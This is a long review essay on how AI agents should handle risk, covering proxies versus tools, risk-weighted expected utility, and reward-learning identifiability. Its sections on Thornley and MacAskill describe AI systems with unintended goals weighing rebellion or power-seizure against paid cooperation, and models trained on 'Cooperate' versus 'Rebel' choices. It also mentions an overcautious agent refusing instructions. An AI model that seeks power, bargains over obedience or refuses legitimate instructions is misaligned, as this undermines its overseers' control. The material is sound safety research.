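If people are still cautious when the question is clear and they know the accurate odds, the model has to represent that caution, either in the reward, as for Chloe, or in a separate term for risk, as for Ben. The model needs that term even if we believe Ben is making a mistake. Wakker describes how he, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto used prospect theory in 2001 to correct people's stated preferences. They treated the distortions in the theory as biases and removed them to recover values better suited to judging people's welfare. A learner could do the same with Ben, using the 4% weight to explain the detour and then discarding it, which leaves a fall at its proper value of −100 points. Ben's choices can't settle whether an agent acting for him should then take the edge, because that depends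 on how agents ought to handle risk.

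## The view that an agent's handling of risk should be chosen, not copied

An agent that has understood Ben correctly could still take either the detour, as Ben would, or the edge, which loses 2 fewer points on average. Inferring a person's risk attitude does not require an agent to adopt it. Kwon and colleagues' robot, for example, predicted people's caution without becoming cautious itself.

Several philosophers and AI researchers think that someone should choose the agent's risk attitude deliberately, though they disagree about who should choose and how cautious the agent should be. Developers already influence risk attitudes to some extent, intentionally or not. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse in economic tasks.

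### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think about an AI agent that makes decisions for someone. A proxy represents its user, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results. Its developers set its risk attitude, and users choose a tool much as investors choose a fund.

The choice between a tool and a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a wild bet with your retirement savings and wins, leaving you slightly richer than a safe investment would have. You have lost nothing if caution is only your strategy for having money later, but the adviser has still wronged you if you also mind people taking risks with your savings. People who see caution as a strategy can accept a tool with a better strategy, while people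 who mind the risk itself have reason to want a proxy. A proxy also speaks for its user, so an assistant that sends emails much bolder than you would write misrepresents you, even if the emails get results.

Investing is the strongest case for treating an agent as a tool whose handling of risk is chosen rather than copied from its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an example from the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grows by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. An agent that copied a nervous client's every choice would probably end up near the lower figure. But the aggressive portfolio's largest loss in that period was 44%, against 14% for the conservative one, so it was the better choice only for someone who could leave the money invested through such a loss.

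Developers could also choose an arrangement in between, such as letting an agent copy its user within limits, starting it at a default that moves part of the way towards the user, offering a menu of agents with fixed attitudes, or making an agent more cautious as the stakes rise. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour guardrails on any agent that copies its user. Without them, a self-driving car might imitate an owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the limit, and a financial agent might put all of a sufficiently reckless client's money into lottery tickets.

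Developers have their own interest in such limits, because they share responsibility for what the agent does. A Canadian tribunal, for example, made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised. Clatterbuck and colleagues also want developers to publish track records, such as how often an AI travel agent's users miss their flights and how long they wait at airports. Publishing these is easier for a tool that behaves the same way for everyone than for thousands of proxies that each behave differently.

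### When the user's attitude is unknown

An agent needs some attitude to risk before it knows anything about its user. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes choosing for a person as if they were as risk-avoidant as anyone could reasonably be, unless you know otherwise. In Buchak's example, you drive a carpool and discover that the seatbelts in the back don't work. You would need your passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

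Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts losses but not missed gains. A client whose adviser is too timid can fairly complain, because the adviser has deprived them of a chance at something they value. Assuming that losses matter more is already risk-averse, so a developer who adopts the rule is applying their own risk attitude. The seatbelt case is persuasive largely because the caution takes only a few minutes, so it is weak evidence about retirement savings, where caution can cost half the money.

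The obvious alternative is to find out the user's attitude to risk, but Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the usual method works. Economists often give people a list of paired lotteries and ask them to choose one from each pair. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10. In both, the chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery in the first four rows, then switches. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants switched later.

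Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that numbers fitted to hypothetical choices like these vary too much with the stakes, the probabilities and the context, so an agent trained on them would probably overfit and act in ways its user rejects. They put more trust in records of what people actually do, and in asking people how willing they are to take risks. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, answers to that question predicted behaviour in experiments with real money, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's risk attitudes.

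This is in tension with Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion that there is no general trait of risk aversion. But their evidence came from 25 students pricing lotteries, and a broad question about someone's life may capture a tendency that lottery prices miss. Even so, an agent can learn from the answer that a user is cautious, but not how much they would pay to be sure of catching a flight. Developers can't count on a language model to fill in the rest from a description of the user, either. Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models given a persona made reasonable decisions in simple settings but did worse in more complex ones.

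### Caution that expected utility forbids

Whether to copy an attitude might depend on whether the attitude is rational. Everyone in this debate accepts a concave utility for money. The dispute is about people who are cautious beyond that, as in the Allais choices. Buchak defends them in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best. Its value is

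REU = u(x₁) + g(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + g(p₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, p₃ the chance of getting x₃ or better, and so on. You start with the worst outcome, which you are sure to equal or beat, and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function g of its probability. If g(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If g(p) = p², you count an improvement with a 50% chance at a quarter of its size, so you give the worst case relatively more weight than expected utility does.

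The arithmetic resembles cumulative prospect theory without the reference point, but Buchak means it as an account of rational choice. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, yet one may think that guaranteeing something decent best serves their aims while the other would rather make something excellent possible. Buchak sees no reason why rationality should require everyone to strike this balance the same way.

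With a square-root utility and g(p) = p², the theory reproduces the majority choices in Allais's original question. In millions of francs, the sure 100 (option A) is worth 10, and option B is worth

0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × (22.4 − 10) ≈ 9.92

The person therefore takes A. Removing the 89% chance of 100 million from both options leaves C, worth 0.12, and D, worth 0.22, so the person takes D.

One standard reply is that someone could drain such a person's money. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that theories like Buchak's violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which exposes anyone who follows them to "money pumps". The Allais numbers are enough to build one. Suppose the person owns B, and the organisers settle it in two draws. In the first, the person has an 89% chance of getting 100 million, which ends the game. Otherwise, a second draw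 gives a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million.

Before the first draw, the person prefers A, so they pay a small fee to swap B for a sure 100 million. If the game goes to the second draw, the sure 100 million is worth 10 to them and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million is worth about 18.5, so they pay another fee to swap back. They have then paid two fees and hold the lottery they started with. If the game ends at the first draw instead, they have paid one fee and gained nothing from it.

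A person who foresees this can refuse the first trade, or make it and then resolve to keep the sure sum. Either way they avoid the loss, but only by passing up a trade that looks attractive when it is offered. The two sides disagree largely about whether that is irrational. The question may matter less for a machine, since developers could try to train it to keep to its plans. It matters for tools, because their developers have to defend the attitude they choose, but it hardly matters for a proxy, which is supposed to match its user whether or not the user is rational.

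### One choice or thousands

Another argument against copying people's caution is that agents choose far more often than people do. Many people would turn down a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many of them would accept 100 such flips, because the average gain is $125 a flip and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if agents let people make many more decisions of the same kind, even cautious users may start to behave like expected-utility maximisers.

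The philosopher Johanna Thoma extends this reasoning from one user to many in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). Thoma asks whether an agent is a proxy for the individual user or for the developers and regulators who decide how every copy behaves. Suppose 1,000 users each face a choice between $100 and an 80% chance of $130. For a single user, taking the $100 is reasonable. For the developer, 1,000 independent gambles pay about $104,000 in total, with less than a 1% chance of paying less than the $100,000 users would get by all taking the sure sum. The developer therefore has reason to prefer something close to risk neutrality across these choices.

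About 200 of those users would get nothing, though, and the other 800 users' winnings don't help them unless somebody shares the money. The argument is therefore stronger for 1,000 small decisions on behalf of one person than for one decision on behalf of each of 1,000 people. It also depends on the gambles being independent. Copies of the same model may all make the same mistake at once, in which case the losses don't average out. Thoma concludes that whom the agent represents is a difficult and practically important question.

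### Agents that want little

Thornley and MacAskill would set the agent's attitude for a reason that has nothing to do with its users' preferences. They worry that an AI system may end up with goals its developers never intended and try to seize power to achieve them. Their proposal is to make such an agent risk-averse in resources, meaning things like money and computing power, so that people can pay it to cooperate. The ideal they suggest is the utility function

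u(w) = 1 − e^(−kw)

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and k sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Their running example uses k = 0.01. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent accepts and rejects the same bets however rich it is.

This is just diminishing marginal utility, so the agent follows expected utility theory exactly. It seems cautious only because extra money loses value for it so fast. With k = 0.01, $394 has a utility of 0.98, and even the entire universe cannot have a utility above 1.

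Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves it with nothing if it fails. Suppose also that it gives people only a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x exceeds about $393. Spread out as a wage, that is roughly 10 cents a day. An agent that was risk-neutral in resources and equally distrustful would hold out for 98% of the universe.

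A wide range of k would work. With k 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer is about $3.9 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable system. But k can also be too large. If it exceeds about 0.07, for example, the agent is so cautious that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an agent this timid could still manage other people's money, because its caution applies only to its own resources and developers can design its pay to encourage whatever attitude they want towards the user's. Hedge funds similarly use bonuses to encourage bolder trades from traders who are cautious about their own wealth. The proposal is therefore compatible in principle with either a proxy or a tool, but in practice it relies on training that keeps the two attitudes separate. An agent that applied k = 0.01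 to a user's savings would prefer $500 for certain to a 99% chance of $1 million.

A clever agent might reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, because the preference looks so odd. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the usual arguments against risk aversion don't apply to this kind. It satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the agent can't be money-pumped. Repetition doesn't undermine it either, since an agent that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set. With k = 0.01, the agent values the 1,000 gambles from Thoma's problem at about $87,000 in total and takes $100,000 instead, although the gambles would almost certainly pay more. This shows that the preferences are consistent, but it doesn't quite show that an agent would keep them on reflection, since people also give up consistent preferences they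 come to find foolish.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that the proposal has limits. If an agent is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid, no offer will work, so they expect the method to help mainly with systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful. Extreme caution could also make an agent disobedient, since one that cared only about human welfare might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a disaster. Payment helps if the agent can spend it on making the disaster less severe. An agent 90% sure of being able to do so would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. Larger increases remain a problem, and they advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

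They also argue that this attitude is unusually easy to reward correctly, because a trainer can calculate the right choice between two lotteries. One method they propose works in any training environment where the total reward can take more than two values. The developer pays the agent real money at each step, in amounts that make its utility rise in proportion to the reward. If each unit of reward should add 0.1 to utility and k is 0.01, three successive rewards of one unit earn payments of $10.54, $11.78 and $13.35. The payments grow because each further dollar adds less to the agent's utility. Ordinary training for reward then also trains the agent to maximise the chosen utility function.

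### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers can safely train models on small gambles, but Thornley and MacAskill worry about a choice with enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, on lotteries with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it choices between lotteries with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each choice, a "Cooperate" option offered a better chance of a modest prize, and a "Rebel" option offered a worse chance of a vast one.

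*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* compares several methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked answers. Tie training does the same but includes questions in which the best options are exactly equal. Direct preference optimisation shows the model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one. Activation steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a fixed vector to its internal activations as it runs. The workshop abstract gives slightly different results from the July 2026 paper, so the table shows both.

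| Method | Safe choices, July paper | Safe choices, workshop abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 2.45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 65% |
| Tie training | 70% | 67% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% | 46% |
| Activation steering | 39% | poor on this model |

These are large changes from so little training, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families. But the best versions still made the wrong choice about 30% of the time, which is far too often for a safeguard against rebellion. A separate model trained to score answers ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, so acting on the attitude now seems harder than recognising it.

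It is also unclear what the models learned. In one medium-stakes question, an agent with $70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if the gamble fails. Under k = 0.01, the correct answer is the gamble with the smaller prize, although it is worth about $665,000 less on average. At these stakes, the target function amounts to minimising the chance of ruin, so a model could get such questions right by always picking the likelier prize. Test questions that penalise excessive caution help to detect this shortcut.

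A follow-up paper, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), gives more reason to suspect shortcuts. When asked to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a list of options, models trained on worked answers or ranked pairs often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a general disposition instead. They wrote a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and put it in the instructions of a frozen copy of each model. They then trained another copy to respond as the frozen one would, without seeing the constitution. The 960 training situations ranged from personal finance to charity and included no two-option menus with stated probabilities. On two Qwen models, the best of 12 constitutions produced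 the target choice in 90% and 95% of questions in unfamiliar formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the older methods. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

Those figures make the new method look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the best of 12 attempts. The training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones. This could be a problem because Thornley and MacAskill want to delay payment for work that is hard to check. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. Both studies also found that caution spread, at least partially, to decisions about a user's money. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but the hedge-fund reply requires developers to prevent such spillover.

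### Training on the worst cases

Developers can also write a risk attitude into the training objective. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, a reward model trained on raters' choices scores them, and training raises the average score while penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues replace this average with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of a set fraction of the worst responses. Their method, RA-RLHF, ranks sampled responses by score and uses the low-scoring ones to update the model.

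Suppose one version of a model scores 8 on 95% of its responses and −10 on the other 5%, while a second version always scores 6. The first has the higher average, 7.1, but it averages −1 over its worst 10% of responses, so training on CVaR at that level favours the second. On the prompts most likely to draw bad responses, RA-RLHF achieved the highest average reward of the methods Chaudhary and colleagues tested.

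RA-RLHF addresses the risk that the model will write something bad, which is different from the risk that its advice will turn out badly. If a model always recommends a dangerous investment and the reward model always scores that advice highly, the worst 10% of its responses score as well as the rest. RA-RLHF can therefore make a model more dependable without making its recommendations more cautious.

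Each RA-RLHF model has one level of caution fixed in training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose level the user can set each time. They rely on another way of writing CVaR. For a score Z and a worst fraction q,

CVaR = max over t of { t − (1/q) × E[max(t − Z, 0)] }

The best t is a threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest. In the example above, t = 8 gives 8 − 10 × (0.05 × 18) = −1, as before. During training, the program draws a random value of q for each prompt and gives it to the language model as an extra input. A small second network learns to predict the right threshold for that prompt and q. The language model has several sets of parameter adjustments, and q determines how it blends them. This adds only about 1% to the number of parameters.

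Liu and colleagues trained on five values of q from 10% to 90% and tested on values in between. The table shows average scores on a benchmark of harmful requests, where higher is safer.

| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model with q stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| RA-RLHF, trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
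| RA-RLHF, trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, a separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One model with adjustable q | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches a set of specialised ones. But so does the single model trained for the worst 10%, which suggests that on this task a developer could always use the most cautious setting. An adjustable level is worth having only where caution makes performance worse in some other way. Writing positive film reviews may be such a task. Over the worst 80% of responses, the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the most cautious fixed model 0.79, though results varied by 0.2 or more between training runs. The main tests also used a very small model (70 million parameters) and automatic scoring instead of human judges.

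An adjustable level of caution suits the compromise between proxies and tools, since developers can limit the range and let users choose within it. But the setting applies to whatever reward the model has learned. If that reward already reflects the raters' caution, training on the worst cases adds more, and nobody can tell how much without separating what the raters value from how they treat risk.

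## Whether choices can separate what people value from how they treat risk

A rater chooses a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130. If a learner knows nothing else about the rater, at least four explanations fit this choice.

Each further dollar may matter less to the rater than the last. If x dollars have a utility of x^α, the rater takes the sure sum when

100^α > 0.8 × 130^α, which means α < 0.85

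A rater who chooses a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130 may instead value every dollar equally but give the 80% chance too little weight. Such a rater prefers the sure $100 whenever the decision weight on the 80% chance is below 100/130, or 0.769. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters give a weight of 0.607.

Or the rater weighs probabilities correctly but doesn't believe the 80%. Any belief below 76.9% is enough.

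A rater who takes the sure $100 may also have preferred the gamble and made a mistake. If reward is measured in dollars and β = 0.1, a Boltzmann-rational rater takes the sure $100 about 40% of the time.

As with the detour that Ana, Ben and Chloe chose, the right action for an agent depends on why the rater made the choice. For example, the agent should take the $100 if each extra dollar matters less to the rater than the one before, but it should take the gamble if the rater made a mistake.

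### Questions that tell them apart

Cut both probabilities to a quarter, so that the choice is between a 25% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $130. Under expected utility this divides both sides of the inequality by four, and the rater still prefers the $100. For the median CPT chooser the options are now worth

w⁺(0.25) × 100^0.88 ≈ 0.291 × 57.5 ≈ 16.7

w⁺(0.2) × 130^0.88 ≈ 0.261 × 72.5 ≈ 18.9

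so this person switches to the $130.

The same question is less useful for detecting a false belief, because someone who thinks "80%" means 70% may reinterpret "20%" differently. You could instead let a fair four-sided die decide whether the original choice counts, which would not change their doubt about the 80%. But adding this first stage can hide probability weighting. When Kahneman and Tversky added a first stage to a similar problem, 78% of people chose the safer option, almost the same share as without it. It is simpler to ask the rater how likely the gamble is to pay.

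Repeating a question exposes errors. A Boltzmann-rational person who prefers the gamble takes the sure sum at most half the time, so if errors are independent, the probability of ten sure choices in a row is at most 1 in 1,024. A rater who remembers the last answer will probably repeat it, so it helps to scatter the repeats among other questions.

| Explanation | Both probabilities quartered | Stated chance of winning | Ten repeats |
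|---|---|---|---|
| Extra dollars matter less | Still prefers $100 | 80% | Mostly the sure sum |
| 80% gets too little weight | Switches, with the median parameters | 80% | Mostly the sure sum |
| Doubts the 80% | Depends on how you cut them | Below 77% | Mostly the sure sum |
| Slipped | Closer to an even split | 80% | Mostly the gamble |

Quartering detects the usual inverted-S weighting, but not every kind of probability weighting. Suppose a rater values every dollar equally but gives each probability p a weight of p^1.2. The 80% chance then gets a weight of 0.765, which is just low enough for the rater to prefer the sure $100. A chance p of winning x dollars is worth p^1.2 × x to this rater. Raising that to the power 1/1.2 gives p × x^0.83, which ranks all such lotteries in the same order and is the expected utility of someone with α = 0.83. The two people therefore can't be distinguished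 by their choices between single-prize lotteries.

Choices involving lotteries with two prizes can separate what people value from how they treat risk. The person with curved utility values a coin flip between $100 and $200 at about $148.60. The person with weighted probabilities counts the first $100 in full and multiplies the extra $100 by 0.5^1.2, or 0.435, for a total of about $143.50. If both are offered a sure $146 instead, the person with curved utility keeps the coin flip, while the person with weighted probabilities takes the money.

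### When any reward fits

Further questions helped because there were few possible explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer from behaviour alone if it assumes nothing about how people decide. They split a person into a reward and a "planner", the process, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour.

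Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could produce the observed behaviour whatever reward it receives. Unlike the ambiguities above, this one cannot be resolved by observing more situations, because such a planner can cover all of them. An agent that relies on the wrong reward can also do great harm. Whatever policy it follows, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

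The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what they in fact do, and always picks the worst action.

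Each of these explanations is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length that fits the same choices. For example, a rater who likes money and is cautious makes the same choices as one who hates money and gets every decision exactly backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation has to be longer than the absurd ones, because it must include the size of every bias and depends on contested judgements about what counts as a bias. They cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing the arguments.

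One reply is that the same argument would rule out simplicity as a guide to physics, since a "law" that lists everything that happens would fit every observation. Few people accept that conclusion. The absurd explanations are built from a complete description of the person's behaviour, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that generates that behaviour. If that program uses the person's real wants and way of deciding to generate the behaviour, the sensible explanation may be as short as any other, even if it is complicated.

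I think that reply works against the informal argument but not against the mirror image, since flipping two signs adds almost nothing to a program. In physics, a redundant pair of minus signs changes no prediction, but in reward learning the developer extracts the reward and trains an agent to maximise it, so the reward's sign determines what the agent pursues.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. A learner needs some of the same assumptions. Assuming that more money is better than less rules out the mirror image, and assuming that people usually report their beliefs honestly makes it worth asking the rater about the 80%. Both assumptions are much weaker than Boltzmann rationality.

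Another option is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps but ran into significant practical problems.

### What a correct model leaves open

Even a learner with the right model of behaviour and unlimited data can't recover everything. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of feedback the same.

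One such change is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving:

new reward = old reward + d × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, and d is the discount factor. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of behaviour from a single environment can reveal whether a potential-shaping term is present. This ambiguity is mostly harmless because such a term never changes which policies are best.

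A second change bears directly on risk. Like the side bet in the earlier example, it moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, so a Boltzmann-rational person's choices don't reveal it. Suppose the learner has watched someone choose only among gambles with an 80% chance of success, and doesn't know what success and failure are worth to them:

| Reward for success | Reward for failure | Average at 80% | Average at 50% |
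|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0 | 104 | 65 |
| 120 | 40 | 104 | 80 |

Both rewards fit equally well. If the chance of success falls to 50%, the person would prefer a sure 70 under the first reward but would prefer to gamble under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can imply almost any expected reward wherever the probabilities differ from those in the training data. The proof assumes that reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the situation and the action.

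Observing the same person under different probabilities reduces the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if the observed environments differ enough (their transition matrices must be linearly independent), a learned reward carries over to new environments even when the learner can't identify it completely.

If raters never make mistakes, their comparisons of finished behaviour reveal only the order of the options. A learner would know that someone prefers $200 to $100 and $100 to nothing, but not whether they would swap the $100 for a coin flip between $200 and nothing. If raters are Boltzmann-rational, the learner can infer this from how often they make mistakes, because mistakes are rarer when the difference in reward is larger. Suppose β = 1 and a rater prefers $100 to nothing 88% of the time and $200 to $100 73% of the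 time. If nothing has a reward of 0, $100 must have a reward of about 2 and $200 about 3. The coin flip is then worth about 1.5, less than the sure $100.

The learner has inferred risk aversion in money from a rater who has never faced a risk. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the rater is just less attentive when both options are good, the learner will wrongly infer risk aversion.

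Choices between lotteries show how much more raters value one outcome than another, even if the raters make no errors. These choices determine the reward up to scale and potential shaping, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would suggest. But this requires raters to follow expected utility theory, so the learner replaces an assumption about raters' errors with one about how they treat risk.

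How much this matters depends on what the program is for. Skalse and Abate point out that a program needs to recover someone's true intentions if it is meant to find out what they want, but not if it is meant only to imitate them.

### Reward inside, risk attitude outside

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give values and risk attitudes separate places in the model. A person collects rewards over several steps and maximises

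E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)]

The rewards r describe the task, and the utility function U describes the attitude to risk.

In a one-step decision, choices can't separate what a person values from how they treat risk. A person whose reward is dollars and whose U is a square root makes the same choices as one whose reward is the square root of dollars and who is risk-neutral in reward. With two steps, their choices can differ even without any risk. Suppose each can have either one payment of $100 or two payments of $50, one at each step. The first person adds up the dollars before taking the square root, so both options are worth √100 = 10 and they are indifferent. The second takes the square root of each payment before adding, so they prefer two payments, which are worth √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, to one payment worth 10.

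So riskless choices carry information about the reward, but inferring U requires risky ones. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U makes no difference when every action has only one possible result. They then assume that the reward is known and ask how well a learner can infer U.

Behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify the utility function U, because several utility functions can fit it perfectly and still recommend entirely different actions once the probabilities or rewards change. A learner that saw all the best policies in every possible environment could identify U exactly, but nobody could collect such data. The paper also provides two algorithms for finite data. One tests whether a proposed U is compatible with the observed choices, and the other finds a compatible U. Neither can determine which of several compatible functions is the true one, and the paper leaves learning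 the reward and U together as an open problem.

The researchers tried the model on 15 members of their laboratory, who said what they would do at each point in a five-step game with money as the reward. Ten let their decisions depend on how much they had already won. Standard models, which use only the current situation, can't represent this, but a curved U can. For example, you may be more willing to gamble for €150 when you already have €1,000. A shifting reference point could also produce this pattern, but a model with U alone can't represent shifting reference points or probability weighting.

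### When the more cautious person looks bolder

The error model has a defect of its own, which appears even if people follow expected utility theory apart from noise. Economists use the Boltzmann formula under the name "logit", along with a close relative, "probit", in which the errors follow a normal distribution. They usually combine it with one of two families of utility functions. One is constant absolute risk aversion, which Thornley and MacAskill proposed for AI agents. The other is constant relative risk aversion, where the utility of x dollars is

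u(x) = x^(1−a) / (1 − a)

and a higher a means more risk aversion. (When a is 1, the utility is the logarithm of x.)

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, imagine two people who choose between a sure sum and a coin flip with the same average. Anne is more risk-averse than Bob (a = 0.8 versus 0.3) and has a lower noise variance (0.5 versus 1). The table shows a probit model's predictions of how often each will take the sure sum, first at the stakes shown and then with every amount tripled.

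| Sure sum or coin flip | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 / $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10, or $4 / $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14, or $6 / $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne chooses the safe option more often than Bob at the lower stakes, as expected, but Bob chooses it more often than Anne when the stakes are tripled, even though neither person's utility function or noise has changed.

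Tripling all the amounts multiplies every difference in utility by 3^(1−a), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. The model turns these differences into choice probabilities, so Bob chooses his preferred option much more consistently, while Anne's choices hardly change. For the first pair, the order flips once the stakes are about 1.96 times as high.

Giving each person their own noise level doesn't remove the problem, since Anne and Bob already have different noise levels. Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals occur for any two different members of either family, whatever the shape of each person's noise. They occur even if the noise varies from one pair of lotteries to another, provided it varies continuously. Applying the noise to certainty equivalents instead of utilities doesn't prevent reversals either.

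Their general condition compares how sharply the two utility functions curve. If A is more risk-averse than B, reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio of second derivatives

u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

has no upper limit. For Anne and Bob the ratio is 0.375 × √x, which grows forever. Over a fixed range of sums it would stay bounded, so the theorem strictly concerns stakes that can rise without limit. The table is more worrying in practice, because tripling a few dollars is enough.

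The remedy is to use a family of utility functions that keeps the ratio bounded. One such family describes each person as a mixture of two fixed utility functions, one cautious and one bolder. If Anne's mixture is 80% cautious and Bob's is 30%, the ratio can never exceed 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. If the standard deviation of Anne's noise is also 3.5 times smaller than that of Bob's, she will take the safer of two options with equal averages at least as often as he does, at any stakes. If her choices are noisier than that, she might not, but the cause would be the noise rather than the choice of utility functions. Another suitable family sets a person's absolute risk aversion at x dollars to 1/(m + cx), where c is the same for everybody and m differs from person to person.

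This matters for reward learning because putting risk aversion into the reward and leaving the rest to β produces this kind of model. A learner that fits it to small gambles could rank its raters correctly for those gambles but wrongly at higher stakes. Real people don't seem to behave like the tripled columns. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by David Bruner in which more risk-averse people chose the needlessly risky option less often.

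### A partial defence

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of the earlier criticism along these lines but think it asks too much. Why should a more risk-averse person always choose the safer option more often? Consider two lotteries that both average $55:

- Safer: a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $100.
- Riskier: a 50% chance of $10, a 25% chance of $50 and a 25% chance of $150.

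A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two lotteries. With logarithmic utility (a = 1), the safer lottery has a certainty equivalent about $2.19 higher. With a = 5, the difference is about a fifth of a cent, because someone this cautious cares about almost nothing except the $10 outcome, which is equally likely in both. If errors are more common when options are close in value, this person should choose almost at random, and so pick the riskier lottery more often than someone moderately cautious. This makes the question a poor test of risk aversion.

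Keffert and Schweizer therefore limit the requirement that a more risk-averse person choose the safer option more often to cases where the strength of the preference, measured in money, also rises with risk aversion. This weaker requirement applies to any choice between a sure sum and a lottery and, with the usual utility families, to the paired lotteries in Holt and Laury's list. They construct a model that always meets it by adding noise to a monetary premium, the amount that would make the worse option as good as the better one. Under constant absolute risk aversion, this is the same as adding noise to certainty equivalents, so they consider the certainty-equivalent model acceptable after all.

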